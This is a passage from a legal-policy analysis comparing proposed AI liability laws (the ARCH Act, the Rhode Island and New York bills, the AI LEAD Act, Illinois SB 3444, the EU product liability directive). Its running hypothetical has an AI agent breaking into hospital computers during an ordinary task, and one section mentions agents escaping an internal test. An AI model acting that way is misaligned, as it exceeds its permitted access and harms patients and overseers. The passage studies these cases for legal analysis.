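The institute's practical argument is that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories, as it explains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It also objects to contracts that pass liability to smaller businesses with little ability to test or fix a model. The bill deals with both problems in its rules on who pays:

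- **Developers along the chain.** Suppose one frontier developer trains a model and another trains it further and sells it. Victims could collect the full award from either, which could then recover a share from the other according to how far each had caused the harm. A developer whose contribution was too remote would owe nothing.
- **Other businesses and users.** Companies that deploy a model or build it into products, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would not be liable under the act, unless a frontier developer in the chain was the same company or under common control. They would remain liable under other laws, so the patients could still sue a hospital for neglecting its security.
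- **Contracts.** A developer could not make a customer reimburse it for these damages, or use its terms of service to force victims into arbitration.

Victims could sue up to six years after discovering their injury. A state attorney general could also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

The bill's right to sue is poorly drafted. It covers "any person suffering catastrophic harm from a violation" of the liability section, but that section makes developers pay for harm without prohibiting any conduct, so there is nothing to violate. A developer would also argue that one injured patient has not suffered "catastrophic harm". A state adopting the bill should specify that each person injured in a qualifying event can sue.

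*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different version, based on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, and their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. The paper treats developers as the companies that can avoid the harm most cheaply. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure, but a hospital that used a model carelessly, for example, would not have to pay for its share of the harm.

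### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Munis reports that Weil has worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on a different kind of strict liability. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), introduced as House Bill 5224, sets no minimum number of victims. It applies when a frontier model does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a competent adult did it, and the user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Only people who were not users of the model could sue under it.

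The developer would therefore be liable much as an employer is for an employee's wrongdoing. It would pay even if it was not at fault itself, but only if the model did wrong. Many wrongs depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, so the bill would have jurors presume that the model had the same intention as a person who acted that way. TechNet objected to this presumption in a later version of the bill, saying it treats a statistical system as if it were human. But the presumption would only distinguish wrongful conduct from accidents, and the developer could rebut it.

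A developer could also avoid strict liability by showing that its model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If a medical chatbot made a mistake that a careful doctor could have made, its developer would not be strictly liable. This defence addresses one of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a plausible but wrong diagnosis leads to a patient's death.

The hospital patients would have a good claim, because a person who broke into the hospitals' computers would have committed a crime. The developer's best defence would be that the user could have anticipated the break-in. That defence becomes more plausible as break-ins by AI agents receive more publicity, so developers might benefit from the industry's bad record. The bill also doesn't define "non-user", and a developer might argue that a patient with an account on its chatbot doesn't qualify.

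The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), House Bill 8052, fixed some of these problems and created others. It let users sue and excluded cases only where the user or an intermediary had intended the harm or been negligent. But it covered developers of any AI system, however small, and kept references to "covered models" without defining them. It also made the human-standard defence an "absolute defense" that would defeat ordinary negligence claims too. If a developer trained a model carelessly but the model's conduct met the human standard, the victim would lose a claim that exists today.

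Neither year's bills became law. In March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding that year's Senate version for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* lists it as dead on June 20. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the 2026 House bill also failed.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which is nearly identical to the 2025 Rhode Island bill. The New York bill covers only the company that first trained the model. BillTrack50 lists it as in committee on January 7, 2026. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends in December.

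| | ARCH Act | Rhode Island, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 | New York, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or infrastructure disruption | None | None | None |
| Models | Frontier models | Frontier models and some modified versions | Any AI system | Frontier models |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | Non-users | Anyone injured | Non-users |
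| Harm the user intended | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### Models that anyone can download

TechNet warned that the 2026 Rhode Island bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, because a developer could be liable for a deployment it did not know about or control. This lack of control also counts in favour of strict liability. A developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall downloaded weights, so it has more reason to consider the risks before release.

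TechNet's objection is strongest where the developer earns little from an open model and others gain a lot. Ramakrishnan notes that open models let independent researchers study their weights, can reduce the power of a few large companies, and may help people find and fix software weaknesses. Suppose an open release, with the same precaution and remaining risk as in the hospital case, is worth $25 million a year to the developer and $60 million to everyone else. Society gains $45 million after costs, but a strictly liable developer would lose $15 million and so doesn't release the model.

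The ARCH Act makes a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from modified versions. The time limit makes the developer's exposure easier to estimate, but it's a rough compromise because people can keep using the weights after five years. It's also unclear whether the bill's general rule, which has no time limit, would still apply then.

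The 2025 Rhode Island bill would be easier on developers of open models. If someone removed a model's safeguards to commit a crime, the developer would not be strictly liable, because that person intended the harm. Weil thinks that a company like Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a biological weapon. He doesn't think liability could reach indirect effects. If Chinese laboratories learnt from Meta's model and OpenAI then rushed out something dangerous to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta liable. For that reason, Weil suggests that legislators may need to regulate open models directly.

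### Crimes by users

Ball would protect developers from claims over other people's misuse of their models, and some of Ramakrishnan's examples support him. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steals the money. Few people would want the developer to pay for that theft just because the model taught effectively.

The Rhode Island and New York bills avoid this by excluding harms that users intended. The ARCH Act instead relies on the size of the harm. If a terrorist used a model to make a chemical weapon that killed 150 people, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had been careful. If the weapon killed 50 and met none of the other thresholds, the victims' families would have to prove negligence or bring another existing claim.

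Some precedent supports strict liability even when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and set off a blast to hide the theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies in charge of the site strictly liable for the damage. The case best fits the theft of a model's weights from a developer. The comparison is weaker when the developer sells access to the model, because courts have been reluctant to apply the same rule to sellers of dangerous things.

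A legislature could instead apply strict liability only to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but the answer is less clear for one that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software. Companies also need to find weaknesses so they can repair their own systems, and a widely available model might help them more than it helps attackers.

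The boundary is easier to defend for pathogens, because few customers need a model that can design one. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) more broadly favours different liability rules for different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. Under this approach, strict liability could apply to designing pathogens and negligence to finding flaws in code.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

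Strict liability would make causation easier to prove in the hospital case. The patients would still have to show that the agent caused their injuries, but not that reasonable care would have prevented them. They could therefore win with computer records showing what the agent did, even if the missing precaution would have stopped fewer than half of such attacks.

Neither Rhode Island's bills nor the ARCH Act would require victims to trace an injury back to a specific decision during a model's development, a task TechNet argues is exceptionally difficult. Victims would have to connect their injury to the model, but could leave the developer to work out what went wrong in training.

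Strict liability doesn't make a model's part in building a weapon any easier to trace. The ARCH Act's joint liability covers only developers that contributed to the same model, so it wouldn't determine which company had to pay if an attacker consulted several companies' models.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But those companies had sold essentially the same drug, whereas one AI model might have given the attacker a crucial instruction and another might have refused. A legislature could require developers to keep records of requests about weapons and presume causation if the records were missing. That wouldn't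 work for a downloaded model, because its developer can't record what people ask it.

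## The case for treating models as products

Under product liability, unlike strict liability, the hospital patients would have to prove that the model was defective. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced a federal bill along these lines in September 2025. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car breaks and injures a child, and asked why AI should be different.

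Unlike a toy car, a frontier model may not count as a product in law. American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which often kept out strict liability claims, according to Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith. Some recent rulings, including *Garcia*, have let product liability claims over software and AI proceed. But customers usually use a frontier model over the internet and never take possession of anything, so a developer can still argue that it sold them no product. Legislators can end that argument by passing a law that defines models as products.

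### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Liability for it is truly strict, since the maker pays however careful its factory was. The AI equivalent might be a server that loads a corrupted copy of a model. Such cases should be uncommon, because nearly every customer uses the same model.

A design defect is a choice by the maker that makes every copy of a product dangerous. Most claims over a frontier model's behaviour would be design defect claims.

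A product can also be defective because its maker gave inadequate warnings or instructions. The hospital patients would never have seen a warning, but a warning could still have protected them if it had led the company running the agent to cut off the agent's access to outside networks.

### Two tests of a dangerous design

Many American courts ask whether the maker could have made the product safer by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and whether omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. In practice they compare the cost of the change, including any loss of usefulness, with the harm it would avoid, which is close to Hand's formula. The $20 million precaution in the hospital case would have avoided $30 million a year in expected harm, so the agent's design was defective. If the precaution had cost $35 million, the design would not have been defective and the developer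 would not have been negligent either.

Lawyers still call this liability strict because the court judges the product, not the people who made it. A developer can't defend itself by showing that its engineers worked diligently or that an outside contractor made the mistake. A shop can be liable for a design it had no part in. These rules matter less for a frontier developer because it designs and sells its own model.

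The other test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, can produce a different result. Suppose the developer had bought the $20 million precaution and the attack happened anyway, and the only further precaution would have cost $15 million to avoid $10 million of expected harm. The patients could not point to a reasonable alternative design, but they could still argue that nobody expects an agent with an ordinary task to break into a hospital.

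Causation is also easier to prove under the expectations test, much as it is under strict liability. If the defect is the agent's tendency to break into computers, that tendency clearly caused the patients' injuries, whether or not a missing safeguard would have prevented them.

However, judges limit the expectations test to cases that people can assess from everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court refused to apply it to how a car's wheel and floor had deformed in a crash, because ordinary drivers do not know how those parts should behave. A developer would argue the same about the inside of a neural network. The patients would answer that their complaint is about a break-in, which anyone can understand.

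California offers a third route. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs show that a product's design caused their injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help the patients a good deal, since the developer has most of the evidence about both.

### Whose product was it, and can strangers sue?

The patients' alternative design might be the same agent with a gate that blocks outside connections until a person approves them. They would need an expert to show that the gate was feasible when the developer released the model and that the agent would still have been useful with it. If the precaution were a team of employees watching the agents, the developer could argue that this monitoring was a service rather than part of the design.

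Suppose the model did come with a gate, and the company that built the agent switched it off to save time. Makers generally aren't liable for alterations they could not have foreseen. But if the developer supplied the switch, a court would probably find that the developer should have expected some customers to use it. The developer would have a stronger defence if the company had retrained the model to ignore its restrictions, although that too is foreseeable when the developer sells a retraining service.

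Bystanders injured by a defective product can usually recover damages from its manufacturer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft allegedly fell off and the car hit another vehicle. California's Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue the manufacturer, reasoning that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product.

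### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's bill would write these rules into federal law. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) defines an AI system as a product, in words broad enough to cover much ordinary software, and makes the developer liable if the claimant proves any one of four things:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
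- the system did not conform to an express warranty;
- the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Only the last ground imposes strict liability. It applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the claimant, so the patients could sue under it. Lanphear notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects and leaves open what counts as a defect in software.

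The drafting widens that gap. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design only on the careless-design ground, where the claimant must already prove a lack of care. It sets no test of defect for the strict ground. The placement of the requirement may be a mistake, since the same sentence refers to "unreasonably dangerous" products, which is the language of the strict ground. As the bill stands, a patient's lawyer would rely on the strict ground and leave the judge to choose a test.

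Claimants also don't need to show an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define this term. Courts have reserved similar exceptions for products with little value and obvious dangers, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Courts would be unlikely to treat a model with millions of users the same way.

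In a careless-design claim, breaking an applicable product safety law would make the system defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Obeying the law would only be evidence in the developer's favour. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444's safe harbour.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, and the headings of its liability sections mention "harm to business". But the hospitals and their suppliers, including the one that lost a month's sales, would probably have to rely on state law, because a company is not normally an "individual". The Supreme Court read the word to mean a human being in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), and the bill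 itself lists individuals separately from corporations.

A deployer (anyone who uses or operates the system) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. A substantial modification must change the system's purpose, function or design in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The developer would escape strict liability only for harm caused solely by such a change, so it might still be liable if its own weak safeguards contributed.

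An innocent deployer could also have to pay. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer may "stand in" for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer is solvent and a party to the case, the court must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong. The stand-in rule makes sense for a faulty chatbot from a foreign start-up, but after a $5 billion attack that bankrupted the developer, it could pass the whole claim to a small company that had only used the model.

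Lanphear doubts that the bill will pass in its current form. Hawley has since moved on to his hacking bill with Chris Murphy, but in September 2026 he was still saying of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. One of his examples was an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room.

### Two later bills

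Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft repeats much of the AI LEAD Act. Title VII has the same four grounds for suing developers and the same two for suing deployers, according to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Stone reports that it also covers financial and reputational harm and requires no proof of an alternative design where the existing design is manifestly unreasonable. According to the summary, "private actors" could sue, a term broad enough to include the hospitals.

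The draft also contains a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, but this would not help patients who never used the agent. A ban on releasing an advanced system until its developer has complied with a federal evaluation programme might help them more. Under the AI LEAD Act, judges could treat that ban as a product safety rule, in which case skipping the evaluation might make the model defective.

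The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model state bill, declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, but leaves each state's defect tests in place. Unlike the institute's ARCH Act, it has no minimum number of victims. It adds three groups of factors for judges to consider: whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols, and whether it tested the model properly before release.

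The control factor would help the hospital patients most. An off switch that nobody could have used in time does not by itself protect the developer from liability, so the developer would need to show more than that staff could have stopped the agent if they had noticed it. The other factors concern the developer's conduct, so a judge applying them would be asking whether the developer had been careful, even though the claim is about a product.

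Under the bill, if someone else substantially altered the model and so caused the harm, that person becomes the manufacturer. The developer must prove this. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count, and neither does any modification the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable. The exception would therefore be of little use to companies that publish model weights. The bill would also require developers to keep test results and activity logs for six years. If records are missing, the judge may assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

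The bill's definition of a frontier model is a weakness. It depends on whether a general model could cause death, severe psychological harm or similar damage if it ran without human control, and it sets no minimum computing power, so many fairly modest chatbots might qualify.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to treat software as a product, the same choice Durbin and Hawley want Congress to make. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. But a major update, or a substantial change to an AI system through continuous learning, counts as a new product, so models already on sale may soon come under the new rules.

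Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, which helps victims who were never customers. Listing a danger in the instructions doesn't make an unsafe product safe. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

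Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them get evidence. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose what is relevant, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights of this kind, but such rights would be new in much of Europe.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. An agent that attacks a hospital while doing an ordinary task could well be an obvious malfunction. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that the defect caused any damage typical of it.

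A further presumption covers cases that are too technical to prove in the normal way. Claimants then need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, without having to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the developer itself knew. For a model that the developer can still update, the relevant knowledge includes discoveries made after release, so the defence gets weaker over time. Member states may remove the defence for certain products. In the hospital case, it would probably fail anyway after the Hugging Face intrusion.

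The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Only human beings can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work and purely financial losses.

Suppose all $3 billion of property damage in the hospital case is to hospital equipment, and $1.5 billion of the remaining loss is purely financial. The directive would then cover only $500 million of the $5 billion loss. The $20 million precaution would reduce the developer's expected payments under the directive by $3 million a year, so the directive alone would give it no financial reason to buy the precaution. The hospitals could still sue under national law, usually by proving fault.

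The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to help with such claims. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, and it would have covered companies as well as individuals. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules made a second directive unnecessary, but those rules do not replace it for a claimant such as a hospital with ruined equipment. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected to the withdrawal.

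| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's product bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a bad design | Reasonable alternative for careless design; none stated for strict liability | The state's existing test, plus factors on control, protocols and testing | The safety the public may expect |
| Help with evidence | The court may infer a defect from the kind of accident | The court may assume the worst if records are missing | Disclosure orders and presumptions |
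| Who answers for an altered model | The deployer that altered it, and the developer unless the alteration was the sole cause | Whoever altered it, if the developer proves that this caused the harm | Whoever substantially altered it outside the maker's control |
| Hospitals' own losses | Probably not covered | Covered as far as state law allows | Not covered |

### A product with no single purpose

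Courts normally judge a design against the product's purpose. A frontier model can write poems, check contracts and repair software, so a change that prevents one kind of harm may make it worse at many useful tasks. If removing a model's knowledge of viruses also made it worse at helping doctors, a jury would have to weigh the lost medical benefits against the harm from a biological attack. This is a serious problem for claims that a model is defective simply because it is too capable.

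This problem is smaller when the alternative is an added safeguard. The patients want a gate on outside connections, and a court can estimate how much the gate would slow the agent without valuing everything the agent can do. Product law also doesn't require a product to have a single purpose. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, and where a developer has named no intended use, the AI LEAD Act lets them infer one from how the developer markets and distributes the system.

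### Products and speech

The Senate bill includes a finding that it sets rules for products "without implicating expressive speech". A congressional finding can't settle a constitutional question, so judges would still have to separate a model's design from the content of its answers. The same distinction appears in the European recitals, under which AI systems are products but information is not. In either jurisdiction, a developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent would argue that the victims were really suing over information.

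The victims could reply that the defect was a weak safeguard against dangerous requests, so their claim doesn't depend on the content of any particular answer. This argument is better than claiming that the answer itself was a defective product. The institute's bill creates a problem by treating a model's outputs as products too.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* suggests that product status would rule out immunity under Section 230. The AI LEAD Act doesn't amend Section 230, though, so immunity would depend largely on how the plaintiffs framed their claim. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a speed-recording feature in a phone app after a fatal car crash, because they challenged the app's design rather than anything its users had published.

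### Testing for a defect in a rare disaster

The AI LEAD Act includes a version of the malfunction doctrine, which covers accidents of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Lanphear objects that nothing is "ordinary" for a large model, because its behaviour depends on its training, its safeguards, where it runs and the prompt. Estimating how much a safeguard reduces the risk is also as hard in a product liability case as in a negligence case.

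But a model, unlike an exploded boiler, still exists after the accident. Experts for both sides could run it thousands of times on the same task in a simulated hospital network, with and without the gate, and count the break-ins. They would need the exact version involved, its instructions and its settings. The institute's six-year rule covers logs and test results but doesn't expressly require the developer to keep the model itself. A legislature could easily add that requirement.

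Simulations would help less in cases where someone used a model to build a weapon. A model that teaches a terrorist chemistry is working as it was built to, and the victims must argue about how well its safeguards should have resisted deliberate deception. No safeguard stops every attempt, so one successful attempt is poor evidence of a defect.

Product liability may also not cover disasters that happen before a developer releases a model. Under the AI LEAD Act's design and strict liability rules, liability depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and the European directive applies only once someone has put the product on the EU market or into service there. If agents escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and injured hospital patients, the developer could defend against a product claim by arguing that it had not yet supplied the product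 to anyone. The patients would then have to prove negligence.

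## Whether a published safety report shows that a developer took care

In a negligence or product liability case, a developer's safety protocol is one piece of evidence, and the jury decides how much it proves. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its protocol and transparency report and followed the protocol before release would not be liable for critical harm unless the victims proved intent or recklessness. This rule is reasonable only if developers that meet those conditions are nearly always careful.

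### What SB 3444 leaves unchecked

Under SB 3444, a developer only has to follow its protocol until release. Much of the danger from agents appears later, when customers connect them to new systems and users find ways around the safeguards. A supporter of this rule could answer that if developers had to keep following the protocol after release, one small lapse years later would destroy the defence. A legislature could avoid this by removing the defence only when the lapse contributed to the harm.

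Neither condition applies if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. Since one condition is following the protocol, the developer could skip the promised tests as well as the report. An exception of this kind is practical because, as Ball notes, developers change their models' weights almost weekly, and not every bug fix needs a new report. But the developer would decide whether tests were necessary before running them, and one purpose of testing is to find abilities that nobody foresaw. The word "reasonably" would let a court reject a careless prediction, but the parties would then be arguing about what the developer should have foreseen, which is the kind of argument a safe harbour is supposed to avoid.

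Developers could also redact either document to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information", without having to explain what they removed or show the full text to anyone. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions and keep the full text for five years, and SB 813 requires the same of the auditors it designates, according to the text on GovBuddy. Some redaction is sensible, because a detailed account of a model's weak points would help attackers. But a reader of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped attackers or only embarrassed the developer.

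The Illinois General Assembly's text also gives developers three ways to qualify without meeting the main conditions.

| Way to qualify | What the developer must do | What it need not show |
|---|---|---|
| Its own documents | Publish both and follow the protocol before release | That its tests and safeguards were good enough |
| The EU's code | Produce a similar protocol and agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements | That it kept to those requirements |
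| Federal testing | Produce a similar protocol and sign an agreement that opens its models to a federal agency for evaluation | That the agency tested the model or was satisfied with it |
| Another state's framework | Comply with a substantially similar one | That any official has checked its compliance |

On the EU and federal routes, the developer must have "produced" a protocol, but the text includes no requirement to publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code in 2025, and in 2024 both agreed to let a federal institute test their models. They might therefore qualify for immunity by doing little more than they already do.

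These two routes could have been the best part of the bill, because they involve outside experts. The EU's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, and federal evaluators can test for biological and cyber risks that a jury would struggle to understand. If the bill required a completed evaluation instead of a signed agreement, the defence would rest on much better evidence. As drafted, a developer that uses the federal route must certify to the state's Attorney General that its agreement qualifies. A false certificate would violate the act, but the act sets no penalty, and it has no rule against false statements in the protocol or the report.

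A developer can't have published a transparency report "at the time of" a release that hasn't happened, so if an agent escaped from an internal test and caused a disaster, the developer would probably have no defence under the main conditions. It might still have one under the exception for similar models, or through one of the substitutes.

### The hundredth victim

SB 3444 can remove liability once a model has seriously injured 100 people, so a larger disaster can cost the developer less. Suppose each serious injury leads to a $10 million claim and there is little property damage. A careless developer that had met the bill's conditions would owe $800 million for an attack that seriously injured 80 people and nothing for one that seriously injured 150. A safeguard such as a faster way to shut an agent down could therefore cost the developer money by keeping the number of serious injuries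 below 100.

Each side would also have to reverse its usual argument in court. The developer would try to prove that at least 100 people had suffered serious injury, a term the bill doesn't define, and the victims' lawyers would play down the injuries. One victim's claim might depend on how serious other victims' injuries were.

The $1 billion test for property damage has a similar problem. Ball, discussing a possible threshold for his own plan, points out that damages are hard to estimate without the litigation that a safe harbour is meant to prevent. He thinks a statute would have to name a neutral party to make the estimate, and SB 3444 does not name one.

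A supporter could reply that every threshold separates similar cases, and that the larger disaster would harm the developer's reputation far more. But a limit on total damages would protect developers from ruinous claims without the sudden drop. If the limit were $1 billion, the 150 victims would share that amount instead of getting nothing.

### When the developer writes its own standard

Few people have publicly defended the idea that a published report should decide who pays. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative, but OpenAI later disowned the safe harbour. Senator Cunningham, who filed the bill, wrote to Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief (PPC Land, 2026). At the subcommittee hearing, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet warned about a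 patchwork of state laws, which is an argument for uniform rules, not immunity. The best replies to the bill's critics therefore come mostly from people defending stricter schemes.

The critics' simplest complaint is that developers would be assessing themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote a California law that sets up a registry of AI auditors, said that the state can't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to KION. Under SB 3444 the developer would also choose which tests to promise. Suppose one developer promises 20 specific tests for break-ins by agents and runs 19 of them, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs two. If both models then attack hospitals, the first developer could lose its defence and the second would probably keep it, even though the first was more careful.

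The reply is that a developer knows its own model best, and any list of tests written into a statute would soon be outdated. A group of academics and civil society experts made a similar case for the original SB 813, which would have given immunity to developers of certified models. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Journalists, customers and rival companies can also criticise a weak protocol once it is public.

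This is a good reason to let developers write their own protocols, as California already does, but a weaker reason to let those protocols decide whether victims get paid. The experts who supported SB 813 wanted independent bodies to set the standards, so their argument doesn't extend to SB 3444, which leaves the standards to the developer. Under SB 3444, a court also could not apply the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry can be careless, because it would compare the developer's conduct only with the developer's own promises.

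The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to immunity even when outsiders set the standards. They argued that a developer can already show a court that it met good standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because of poor ones.

### How much a report proves

A developer can follow a protocol exactly and still do the work badly. In the hospital case, the developer might have promised to test whether its agents could break into networks, then tested them on a small simulated network that was nothing like a hospital's. A jury in a negligence case would ask whether a careful developer would have built a better simulation. Under SB 3444, the jury would ask only whether the developer ran the test it had promised and whether it acted recklessly.

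A published report is good evidence of care only if careless developers find it much harder to produce one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of developers are careful. Suppose also that 95% of the careful ones publish a protocol and follow it, and that 70% of the careless ones do too, because a modest protocol is cheap. The chance that a developer with such a protocol is careful is then

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70) = 67%.

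That is only slightly higher than the 60% assumed without a report. If the developer had instead passed an outside audit that 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would pass, the same calculation would give an 87% chance that it took care.

Publishing a safety report probably does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because most leading developers already publish, though nobody has measured how often each group does so. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill's requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers were already doing. Weil made a similar objection to SB 3444, telling Fortune that the bill offers near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement", as Munis reports.

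Immunity can also weaken a developer's reasons to stay careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that under the first version of SB 813, a developer with a certificate would have little economic reason to look for new risks, and called this a "check-the-box" approach to safety. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the developer, because that version made an exception only for intentional misconduct. SB 3444 is better on this point because releasing a model with known serious faults could count as reckless.

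Defenders of safe harbours can fairly answer that verdicts are also unreliable evidence of care, because they are rare and prone to hindsight bias. Reports appear before anyone is hurt, so customers and regulators can act on them. But a state can get that benefit by requiring the reports, as California does, without giving up victims' claims in exchange.

### Whether it pays to be frank

Lior told Fortune that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had intentionally done something through an AI system. Victims would therefore usually have to prove recklessness, and the developer's report could be their best evidence of what the developer knew. According to Cutinello, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Illinois hearing that at least three leading developers had disclosed in their safety evaluations that their models might give novices meaningful help in building biological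 weapons. If one of those developers had left out a cheap safeguard and an attack followed, the victims' lawyers would quote the disclosure to the jury.

A developer that wants to keep its immunity therefore has a reason to write vaguely, and SB 3444 would allow it to. The protocol would need to contain only a "high-level summary" of the tests and thresholds, and an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do if a model reaches a threshold.

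The best reply is that ordinary liability also discourages frankness, though the two rules discourage different admissions. In a negligence case, a developer gains less by keeping quiet, because it is also liable for dangers it should have found. Under SB 3444, it could safely admit to a moderate risk, since carelessness alone would no longer make it liable. But if it admitted to a grave danger that was cheap to fix, it could lose the whole defence, and the public most needs to hear about dangers of that kind.

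A legislature could protect frank reporting without giving developers immunity. Most states keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical mistakes out of malpractice trials so that doctors can speak openly, but patients can still use their medical records. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from quoting a developer's safety report but let them demand the test results behind it. Plaintiffs could still sue, though they would lose some convenient evidence.

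### What graders have found

Several groups have graded what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety protocols against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A protocol combining the best practices across the twelve would have scored only 52%. Developers could object that the graders held a young industry to the standards of much older ones. The graders answer that the public may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries.

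The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses more than documents. An expert panel graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three overall scores, out of 4.3, as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The table counts the grades in the three areas closest to SB 3444's conditions.

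| Area | Indicators | C− or better | D+ to D− | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
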